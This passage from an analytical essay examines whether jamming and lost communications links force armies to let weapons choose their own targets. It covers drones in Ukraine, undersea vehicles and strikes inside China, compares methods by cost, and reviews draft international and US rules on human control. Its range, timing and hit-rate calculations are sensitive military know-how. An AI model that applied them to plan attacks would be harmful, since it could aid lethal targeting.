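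Software cannot bear legal responsibility. The lieutenant can refuse an unlawful order and can stand trial for obeying one. The Army manual makes commanders responsible for what their subordinates do, even when they have delegated the authority to decide, so a commander would remain responsible for launching a weapon. But if the commander sends a weapon instead of a lieutenant, no second person is at the crossroads to object. Burak Oktenli writes for the Modern War Institute that commanders and operators have legal authority that an autonomous weapon lacks.

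A commander also comes to trust a lieutenant by training with them. For a weapon, testing would have to take the place of that shared training. Testing has one advantage over training people, because every copy of the software should respond in the same way to the same input, but every copy also shares the same faults. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) raised the possibility that a revised American directive would shorten testing. Shorter testing would weaken the case for treating a weapon like a trusted subordinate.

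The analogy therefore supports giving machines less freedom than its advocates may expect. Under Army guidance, a commander would give tight instructions to a new lieutenant whom nobody had trained with, who knew little about the situation and who faced legal ambiguity. Most weapons that choose their own targets are more like that lieutenant than like the paratroopers in Sicily.

### Commander's intent for drones

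*Commander's Intent for Machines* (Corbett, 2025) suggests turning the key tasks in a commander's intent into instructions that a drone can follow when jamming separates it from its operator. Matthew Corbett, a US Army lieutenant colonel who leads a research team at the Army Cyber Institute, published the proposal with the Modern War Institute at West Point in July 2025.

His example is a reconnaissance mission. Before launch, a unit ranks the enemy systems it most wants to find and marks the areas where they may be. When the drones lose contact, they visit those areas in turn, and software compares the objects in their video with the list. If GPS fails, the drones estimate their position from motion sensors and a map they build of their surroundings.

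When a drone finds a match, it calculates the object's coordinates and flies back towards its operator until the link returns. It then reports the location, and the unit can fire artillery at the target. The drone doesn't need to attack anything itself, so a person can check the report and decide what to do, even though there was no link when the drone found the target.

A drone flying back at 72 kilometres an hour needs more than eight minutes to cover 10 kilometres, and in that time a truck at 50 kilometres an hour can travel about 7. The method therefore suits a parked air-defence system much better than a moving convoy. A second drone could keep watching the target, or a relay could shorten the journey, but either would need more equipment.

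Small measurement errors matter too. If a drone at 100 metres looks down at an angle of 10 degrees, an object on flat ground is about 570 metres away. If the true angle is 9 degrees, the distance is about 630 metres, so a one-degree error would make an artillery shell miss by about 60 metres. Any error in the drone's own position adds to this. Corbett acknowledges that no single military drone had all the necessary abilities, and that researchers had done little work on turning written military orders into tasks for machines.

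A more basic objection is that key tasks are only one part of commander's intent. The Army manual defines them as what the force as a whole must do, as distinct from tasks for a particular unit. Subordinates use them to decide what to do when the plan no longer fits. A drone that visits a fixed list of places when its link fails is following a backup plan, which is useful but lacks the judgment that makes mission command valuable.

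That limitation also makes the proposal safer. Corbett argues that specific, close-ended tasks are a good way to keep people involved in decisions to attack. He allows that one of the tasks could be to destroy a target, in which case existing policy would apply. Under the American directive, a drone that used the same list to attack any matching vehicle would be selecting its own targets.

### When silence is a choice

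A weapon may be out of contact for reasons other than jamming. Ships and aircraft often keep radio silence to avoid revealing where they are, and seawater blocks most radio signals. A drone over a well-defended country may also lose contact if the enemy attacks the satellites and relays it depends on.

| Case | What link remains | How long contact may be missing | Whether a person can choose the target first |
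|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed ship or aircraft staying silent | It can receive broadcasts | Hours or days | Yes, the crew can choose until launch |
| Uncrewed ship or aircraft staying silent | It can receive broadcasts and risk a short transmission | Hours or days | Yes, if someone is tracking the target or the craft sends a picture |
| Uncrewed undersea vehicle | Slow radio near the surface, sound, or a buoy | Hours or weeks | Yes for a ship in port, often no for a passing submarine |
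| Missile aimed at a fixed site | It needs none after launch | The whole flight | Yes |
| Drone searching inland for mobile launchers | A satellite or relay, when one works | Minutes or the whole flight | Only if someone has already found the launcher |

Emission control means limiting radio and radar transmissions to avoid detection, and headquarters on land increasingly need it too. An article in C4ISRNET argues that leaders should state their intent in advance, because constant communications will bring attacks on the command post. It draws on submarines' "silent running" and the war in Ukraine.

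A silent ship can still receive broadcasts, since listening reveals almost nothing, but it can't report what it sees. If a satellite or patrol aircraft is following an enemy cruiser, headquarters can broadcast the cruiser's position and the silent ship can fire without using its own radar. Captains are used to working this way. RAND's *Command and Control in U.S. Naval Competition with China* (2020) describes mission command as having been central to the US Navy's culture for centuries.

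A crewed ship or stealth aircraft also carries people who can choose targets, so it can stay silent without leaving that choice to software. Its missiles may need to search for a moving ship, as LRASM would, but the crew can select which ship they search for. A missile can also transmit once it has flown far enough away, since this reveals its own position and not that of the ship or aircraft that launched it.

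Uncrewed vessels and aircraft are a harder case. An uncrewed patrol boat that finds an unexpected ship could send a still picture in about three seconds over a link like CODE's, then wait silently for an answer. If an enemy located the boat from that transmission and fired a missile that took ten minutes to arrive, a boat travelling at 30 knots could by then be anywhere within an area of about 270 square kilometres. The transmission still carries some risk, because the missile might find the boat with its own sensors.

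An uncrewed stealth aircraft can reduce the risk of detection by transmitting to a satellite in a narrow beam, which is hard to intercept. It can also wait to transmit until it is about to attack. A bomb exploding a minute later will reveal that an aircraft is nearby anyway, so a three-second transmission gives away less then than it would on the way in. If the aircraft has to remain hidden after the attack, or can't reach a satellite, its commanders have to choose between missing some targets and letting software select them.

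### Under the sea

Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio waves. Low frequencies penetrate further. For the frequencies that navies use to reach submarines, a good approximation is:

Penetration depth in metres = 250 ÷ √frequency in hertz

At 20,000 hertz, a radio signal 1.8 metres underwater has about a seventh of the power it had just below the surface, and 10 metres of water weakens it by a factor of about 75,000. GPS signals, at much higher frequencies, fade within about a centimetre.

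Very powerful transmitters on shore can still send text to a submarine near the surface or trailing an antenna. At 200 bits per second, a 256-bit order takes 1.3 seconds and a 20-kilobyte picture takes more than 13 minutes. The submarine can't reply the same way, because a radio wave at 20,000 hertz is 15 kilometres long and transmitting it efficiently takes an antenna far larger than a submarine.

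Sound travels much further through water than radio does, but at only about 1.5 kilometres per second. If an undersea vehicle had an acoustic link carrying one kilobit per second, a 100-byte report of a possible submarine, with its direction, speed and likely type, would reach an operator 10 kilometres away in about 7.5 seconds. The operator's approval would take about 7 seconds to come back. This delay leaves time for a human decision if the vehicle can keep tracking the submarine, although the operator might also want a recording of its sound, which would take longer to send. Over 100 kilometres, sound takes more than a minute each way and the data rate is usually far lower. An enemy can also hear the transmission.

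These limits matter less when a crewed submarine attacks, because its crew listens to the target through sonar and chooses it before firing. Many heavy torpedoes also trail a wire through which the crew can steer them, much as an FPV pilot steers a drone through a fibre-optic cable.

The need for onboard selection is much stronger for an uncrewed vehicle that waits in a strait for weeks, because nobody can know beforehand which submarine will pass, or when. The vehicle could send up a radio buoy to request approval. A submarine travelling at 10 knots covers about 600 metres in two minutes, so the vehicle might be able to follow it while a person decides. But the buoy could alert the enemy, and bad weather or jamming could block the reply.

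Navies gave machines this kind of choice long before modern AI. During the Cold War, the United States deployed the CAPTOR mine, which released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a submarine and was meant to ignore surface ships. Submarines are relatively suitable targets for such a weapon because civilians rarely travel in them. The main danger is attacking a friendly or neutral country's submarine. A weapon that attacked surface ships in the same strait would have to distinguish warships from tankers, ferries and fishing boats.

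### Strikes deep inside defended territory

A war over Taiwan could combine several of these problems. Chinese forces would try to break American networks, and jamming Starlink locally would be much easier than jamming it over the whole island. American aircraft might also maintain radio silence, and their targets could be hundreds of kilometres inside China.

Airfields, ports, bridges and fuel depots don't move, so planners can choose them as targets before launch, as Ukraine's planners do with Russian refineries. A ship crossing the Taiwan Strait moves, but satellites, aircraft and submarines may already be tracking it. Commanders can then choose it before launch and send the missile one late update if a link is available. The ship may still be hard to identify, because China has practised carrying military vehicles on civilian ferries, which is a reason for a person to look at it before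 launch.

Mobile missile launchers on land are the hardest targets to choose in advance because they can leave a tunnel, fire and drive away. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour takes 100 minutes to cover 1,500 kilometres. In that time, a launcher moving at 60 kilometres an hour could travel 100 kilometres. A missile flying at 6,000 kilometres an hour takes 15 minutes, which limits the launcher to 15 kilometres. Faster missiles can therefore reduce the need for onboard searching, but they are expensive, and a 15-kilometre radius is still a large area to search.

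The alternative is a drone that is already circling nearby when a launcher appears. A person may be able to approve the attack over an intermittent link. Suppose the link works for one minute in every ten, and the launcher comes into view at an unpredictable time and stays for four minutes. The chance that the link will work while the launcher is visible is about 50%. That falls to 20% if the launcher stays for one minute, but contact is almost certain if it stays for nine.

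If the link never returns, a drone that needs approval can't attack a launcher that nobody had already found. The third premise comes closest to being true in this case, because even if the drone brought its pictures home, the launcher would have moved by the time anyone saw them. Software that selects launchers could catch some of these targets if the drone's sensors still worked. They might not, because the Pentagon's 2024 report on China's military, which Kania cites, lists infrared and optical systems among the possible targets of Chinese electronic warfare.

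A wrong choice could also be far more dangerous here than in the other cases. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and its launcher looks much the same with either. A drone with orders to destroy any DF-26 launcher might attack part of China's nuclear force, and Chinese leaders could interpret the attack as the start of an attempt to disarm them. American commanders could keep the drone away from known nuclear bases, but in a crisis the launchers may already have left those bases.

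## Whether autonomy is forced or only cheaper

A drone hunting mobile missile launchers deep inside China may have to choose its own targets or attack nothing. Most drones in Ukraine are not in that position, yet people often say that jamming "forces" armies to adopt autonomous weapons in both cases. The fourth premise, that a rule requiring human control can't last, depends on what "forces" means. Few armies would obey a rule that made them lose a war, but they might obey one that only made their drones more expensive.

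### Three meanings of "forced"

The claim that communications denial forces armies to let weapons select targets can mean three things:

- Necessity: nothing else works. Under jamming, attacks on targets that a person selected fail.
- Cost: other methods work, but no army can afford them in the numbers it needs.
- Rivalry: other methods work and are affordable, but self-targeting weapons give an edge, and an army that gives up this edge expects its enemy to take it.

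Each claim needs different evidence. One affordable alternative is enough to refute the claim that autonomy is necessary, and fibre-optic cable is one within about 25 kilometres of the crew. Showing that autonomy is cheaper requires comparing it with the cheapest method that keeps a person choosing the targets. The claim about rivalry holds if one side gains from weapons that choose their own targets and the other can't match that gain in some other way.

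Writers often cite competitive pressure as proof that autonomy is necessary. The *Foreign Affairs* essay, for example, starts with severed links but ends by claiming that the side waiting for human approval will lose because it is slower. The hit rates that CSIS collected are also easy to misread. They suggest that guidance software gives a large advantage over a jammed radio, but pilots had selected the targets.

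In October 2026 the Ukrainian news site LB.ua published an interview with Maksym Savanevskyi under a headline that translates as "It is no longer possible to stop development". Savanevskyi is communications director of The Fourth Law, which makes the TFL-1 guidance module. He may well be right, since both armies want the technology. But that rivalry could make development impossible to stop even if drones with human-selected targets can still get through.

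### What each answer to jamming costs

The table compares five ways to keep a drone useful under jamming with software that selects targets itself.

| Method | What adds to the cost | Range | Who selects the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-hopping radio | A better radio and antennas, and new ones when the enemy learns the band | About 15 km for a drone at 5 metres over smooth ground, less near a jammer | A person |
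| Mesh modem | A modem on every drone, and enough relays in the air | Up to 175 km reported | A person |
| Fibre spool | The fibre, and a bigger drone or a smaller warhead | Usually 15–25 km | A person |
| Satellite terminal | The terminal, the service and an aircraft that can carry the antenna | As far as the aircraft can fly, where the service works | A person |
| Vision-guidance module | A chip and sometimes a camera | The last 100 to 1,000 metres | A person, before the link fails |
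| Self-targeting software | An image processor, training pictures and regular updates | As far as the drone can fly | The software |

Any list of prices would soon mislead, because the price of fibre alone has fluctuated by a factor of two to six. It is more useful to ask how much an army should be willing to add to the price of a drone. If only the cost of equipment matters:

Cost per hit = (price of drone + price of addition) ÷ share of drones that hit

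An addition to a drone is worth buying if it increases hits by a larger percentage than it increases the drone's price. Jajcay's team hit with 43% of its sorties, and perfect guidance would have raised this to about 62%, or 44% more hits. A module that provided such guidance would have been worth up to 44% of the drone's price.

By Yas's estimates, about 50% of working fibre-optic drones hit their targets, while as few as 30% of radio drones reached theirs. In the worst sectors, a spool of fibre would therefore be worth at least 67% of the drone's price. The midpoints of the ranges CSIS reports are 15% without guidance and 75% with it, which would justify a guidance module costing four times as much as the drone. An army might pay more than these amounts, because a failed flight also wastes the crew's time and exposes it to attack.

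These calculations explain why armies buy spools and guidance modules, but they don't justify letting software choose the target. That would be justified only if the software beat the best method that leaves the choice to a person, not just an unprotected radio.

Suppose Jajcay's team flies 100 sorties and jamming stops 31 of them, 21 after the pilot has found the target and ten before. The team's unjammed drones hit about 62% of the time, so target lock would add about 13 hits from the 21 late failures. Self-targeting software that found and correctly chose a target half the time would add only about three more from the ten early failures. The 21-to-10 split is an assumption, but near the front most of the benefit probably comes from following a target rather than choosing one.

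The argument from cost is much stronger far behind the front if the link nearly always fails before anyone has found a moving launcher. Target lock then adds almost nothing, and any extra hits have to come from software that searches for targets.

### If a free, unjammable link existed

If armies would still want weapons that choose their own targets even with a data link that cost nothing, weighed nothing and always worked, something other than jamming must be driving the demand.

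A shortage of operators is one possible reason to make weapons autonomous, and an article in the defence publication War on the Rocks lists it alongside jamming. The shortage is real, but by a rough calculation the final decision accounts for little of it.

Russian crews launch about 10,000 FPV drones a day. If a crew of four manages five flights a day, this takes 8,000 people. If software flew the drones, searched for targets and sent a picture of each one for approval, 21 people working eight-hour shifts could approve 10,000 targets at one minute per picture. If the software sent ten doubtful pictures for every good one, the army would need about 230 people.

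The army couldn't release all the other operators, because people would still have to transport, arm and launch the drones. It would also need spare supervisors to handle bursts of attacks. Even so, most of the saving in staff comes from automating the flying and searching. A shortage of operators is therefore a good reason to automate those tasks, but a weak reason to remove the person who approves the target.

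The other possible reason for making weapons autonomous is speed. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a law journal article by a US Army lawyer, quotes American officials who expected people to play a smaller part in military decisions. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy told senators that humans should supervise more of the process so that decisions could come at "the speed of relevance". In 2024 Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, doubted that a person could remain involved in every autonomous decision. O'Shaughnessy's reason was speed, and neither official mentioned lost communications links in the quoted remarks.

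Speed matters most in defence. If 100 drones approach a base within one minute and a person needs a minute to assess each, the base needs 100 people, even with a perfect communications link. But an attacker who has found a parked rocket launcher can usually wait a minute for a person to assess it.

Much of the delay in an attack also comes before anyone approves it, and AI has shortened that delay while people have kept the decision to kill. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that AI has greatly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes in Iran, mostly through systems that help people process data. It adds that this has not brought strategic success, and that drone autonomy still needs pilots to be significantly involved. In Ukraine, Kostiuk and colleagues likewise find that AI has helped mainly by shortening the time between collecting information and acting on it.

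Even with the free link, some armies would still want machines to select targets. CSIS wants the American directive to cover command software that does this, and such software can run at a headquarters with a working cable connection. An army might want it because a large war produces more possible targets than its staff can examine. The free link would remove one reason for self-targeting weapons, but an army facing mass attacks or too much data would still have others.

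### If an enemy cut every link

If no weapon can communicate after launch, planners can send a missile to a target that somebody has already found, or send it to search an area. The first missile succeeds only if the target is still there, and the second only if it finds and recognises a suitable target.

There is little reason to make a weapon search for a refinery or a bridge, because the target doesn't move and planners can decide which part of it to hit. Software that attacks the first object matching a description might hit something much less valuable.

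Whether a missile needs autonomy to hit a mobile launcher depends on how old the information about the launcher's location is. Suppose a launcher stays at each site for an hour, and a scout finds it at a random point during its stay. If a missile arrives 15 minutes later, there is a 75% chance that the launcher is still there. A searching missile that finds a launcher 40% of the time and recognises it in 80% of those cases succeeds only 32% of the time.

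But if every link is down, the scout may have to fly home with its pictures. If that adds half an hour, the missile arrives 45 minutes after the sighting, and the chance that the launcher is still there falls to 25%. Searching then becomes the slightly better option. Cutting every link therefore makes it harder for people to choose moving targets in advance, even if the missile itself needs no link.

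Armies would probably use both methods, but they would have good reasons to prefer choosing targets beforehand whenever they could find them in time. Russia's recent practice fits this. Most of its Gerans still fly to preset coordinates, and even the self-targeting Molniya in Zaporizhzhia was heading for a petrol station that its operators had chosen.

### The best case for autonomy

Advocates of autonomy can make a strong case without claiming that nothing else works, starting with the cost of keeping up with jammers. When a defender learns which frequency the attacker's drones use, it can retune many of its jammers to match, but the attacker may have tens of thousands of drones in storage with radios for that frequency. Replacing those radios takes parts and labour. Software that lets drones operate without a link avoids this work.

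Links also depend on a few suppliers. China could stop selling fibre, and SpaceX has already disconnected users on both sides. An army may not be able to replace either supplier during a war.

A fallback that works every time is also useful when the link usually works. If jamming stops one flight in ten, an army that launches 200,000 drones a month loses 20,000. Self-targeting software could take over on only those flights, while people still choose the targets on the other 180,000.

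Finally, a rival may develop autonomous weapons first. Russia has already used self-targeting drones. Kostiuk and colleagues warn that Russia and China are systematically collecting battlefield data to train AI models, and that NATO could lose the technological competition. A country that begins only after its enemy has a working system will still need years to gather the data.

Fear of an armed neighbour can also lead states to abandon an existing rule. Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states have left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Most other members have stayed, so the example suggests that states are most likely to abandon such rules when they are close to the threat.

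This argument from cost and rivalry is good, but the drawbacks of autonomy weaken each part of it. Recognition software must be updated too, because an enemy can change its camouflage or build new decoys. The software also needs hardware. The Molniyas that attacked Zaporizhzhia carried computers made by Nvidia, an American company, so Russia had replaced one foreign dependence with another.

Letting a drone choose its own target when it loses communications doesn't always work. Fog can hide the target, and guns can shoot down the drone no matter who or what chose its target. The drone could instead attack a backup target that planners chose before launch. Hitting that target would be less useful than hitting a newly found launcher, but the attack would be much more predictable.

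Self-targeting weapons can also duplicate one another's work. If ten drones that cannot communicate or see one another each pick one of ten trucks at random, they will attack only about 6.5 different trucks on average. Drones that can see or signal to one another can reduce this duplication, but signaling requires a communications link. Kostiuk and colleagues conclude that current limits in communication and reliability make small teams of people and machines more practical than autonomous swarms.

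Even if software chooses the right target nine times out of ten, the harm from the tenth attack can outweigh the benefit of the other nine. An army may accept the risk of wasting a drone on a plywood decoy, but hitting a school bus or a nuclear-armed launcher is a much more serious mistake.

The point about rivals is the hardest to answer, because an army can't control what its enemy does. But it can collect data, train software and test it in exercises without letting it attack on its own. That preserves some ability to catch up, though less than combat experience would. The army would also be building a capability that a rule on human control might cover even before anyone uses it.

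### What a rule would have to say about lost links

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts adopted a report on these weapons on 4 September 2026, according to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!. The report includes a working description of the weapons and a set of elements for a possible agreement, but creates no new law.

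Before the adoption, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained the description in a session for which the United Nations published an automatic transcript. He said that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class and the system decides which members to attack, the system counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. This is close to the American distinction between three tanks on a screen and any tank in a valley. *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), by the non-governmental organisation Article 36, quotes a similar test from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in which the user doesn't choose or even know the specific target.

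In den Bosch also said that the description depends on what a system "is capable of", not its intended purpose. Suppose a drone normally waits for a pilot's approval but searches for trucks on its own when jamming cuts the link. On his reading, it is an autonomous weapon even on flights when the link works, and even if the manufacturer calls the search mode an emergency backup.

The same reading is hard to apply to the many guidance modules that already recognise trucks and mark them for a pilot, because a small software change might let them attack without a pilot. States would have to decide whether a locked setting removes that capability or only hides it.

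They would also have to decide whether an operator must always be able to stop the weapon. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty urged states to keep a draft paragraph on human judgment and control. That paragraph would set limits on time, area, types of target and number of attacks, allow only a human to change the target or the mission, and require a way to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

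The limits on time and area work without a link because a crew can set them before launch. The restriction on changing the mission also works without a link. If no person can reach the weapon, its orders stay the same, and it isn't allowed to search somewhere new just because the link failed.

Deactivation is harder because, if it requires a live order, an enemy could put a self-targeting weapon in breach of the rule by jamming it mid-flight. An earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), called for timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself. A timer would satisfy that wording without any communications link.

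American lawmakers face the same drafting problem. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June 2026. The bill would require operator supervision, ways to intervene in or terminate an attack, and fail-safes that allow manual control. A timer can terminate an attack after contact is lost, but an operator can't take manual control without a link to the drone. Lawmakers would have to specify whether operators must have these powers throughout the flight or only while contact lasts. Liang wrote that the bill's path through Congress was uncertain, and the House version was less specific.

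The ICRC's proposals depend less on a communications link. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It would restrict other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. The paper has no separate rule for lost links, but a weapon could follow both restrictions without a link.

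The restriction to objectives by nature especially suits a weapon out of contact, because a warship's military character doesn't change during the weapon's flight. A civilian bus can become a military objective while it carries soldiers and return to civilian use before the strike, and a weapon without a link can't be updated about the change.

Armies would lose some targets under these restrictions. Both sides in Ukraine use ordinary pickup trucks and motorcycles, which a self-targeting drone could not lawfully attack. The loss would be modest near the front, where pilots can still attack these vehicles with cable-guided drones, but greater on roads 70 kilometres behind it, where pilots need a mesh or satellite link. The restrictions would not remove the danger of attacking nuclear-armed launchers, which are military objectives by nature, so an army would need an additional limit for those.

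Taken together, these texts suggest four provisions for a workable rule:

1. A weapon that loses contact may continue to attack a target or specific group that a person selected.
2. It may search for a class of target only if its crew authorised that search before launch and the rule permits that class.
3. Losing contact never extends the area, the time limit or the number of attacks, and an automatic shutdown counts as a way to stop the weapon.
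4. The crew records the lost-link setting before launch.

The record matters because a one-way drone usually destroys its memory when it hits. The Senate draft would also require records of how systems select targets. Even so, other countries would struggle to check compliance, because identical drones can have different settings. Captured drones could expose some violations, but only after an attack.

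Much of the argument from communications denial would not apply to this kind of rule, since it doesn't require anyone to keep a link working under jamming. The rule would still forbid some attacks an army might want to make, so rivalry would remain an obstacle.

States disagree about how much of this should be binding. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that states should choose the "specific forms and methods" of control themselves, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria wanted negotiations to begin, and complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs. China and the United Kingdom hoped for a new mandate with broad support.

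Türkiye told the expert group that control should not mean "constant direct human control" at every phase. That is reasonable for a missile flying to a chosen bridge. Türkiye also understood the text to allow autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within mission limits that a person authorised earlier. But a government could interpret "functions" broadly enough to include searching for any vehicle in a large area.

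In its statement, Russia relied on existing law and on the claim that autonomous weapons can reduce harm in war. It did not mention jamming. A Reuters report that ThePrint carried in March likewise said that Russia and the United States opposed new binding rules because they considered existing law sufficient. So a rule that handled lost links well might not win their support.

Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), called the September report a sufficient basis for a treaty, although it thought the report failed to reflect all the progress states had made. The November review conference still ended without a mandate to negotiate one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine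 accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the convention's 128 countries will keep talking until 2028.

*Machines should not make life and death decisions*, published on the ICRC's law blog on 3 December 2026, renewed the call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Governments still set their own rules, within the general laws of war, for what a weapon may do when its communications link fails.
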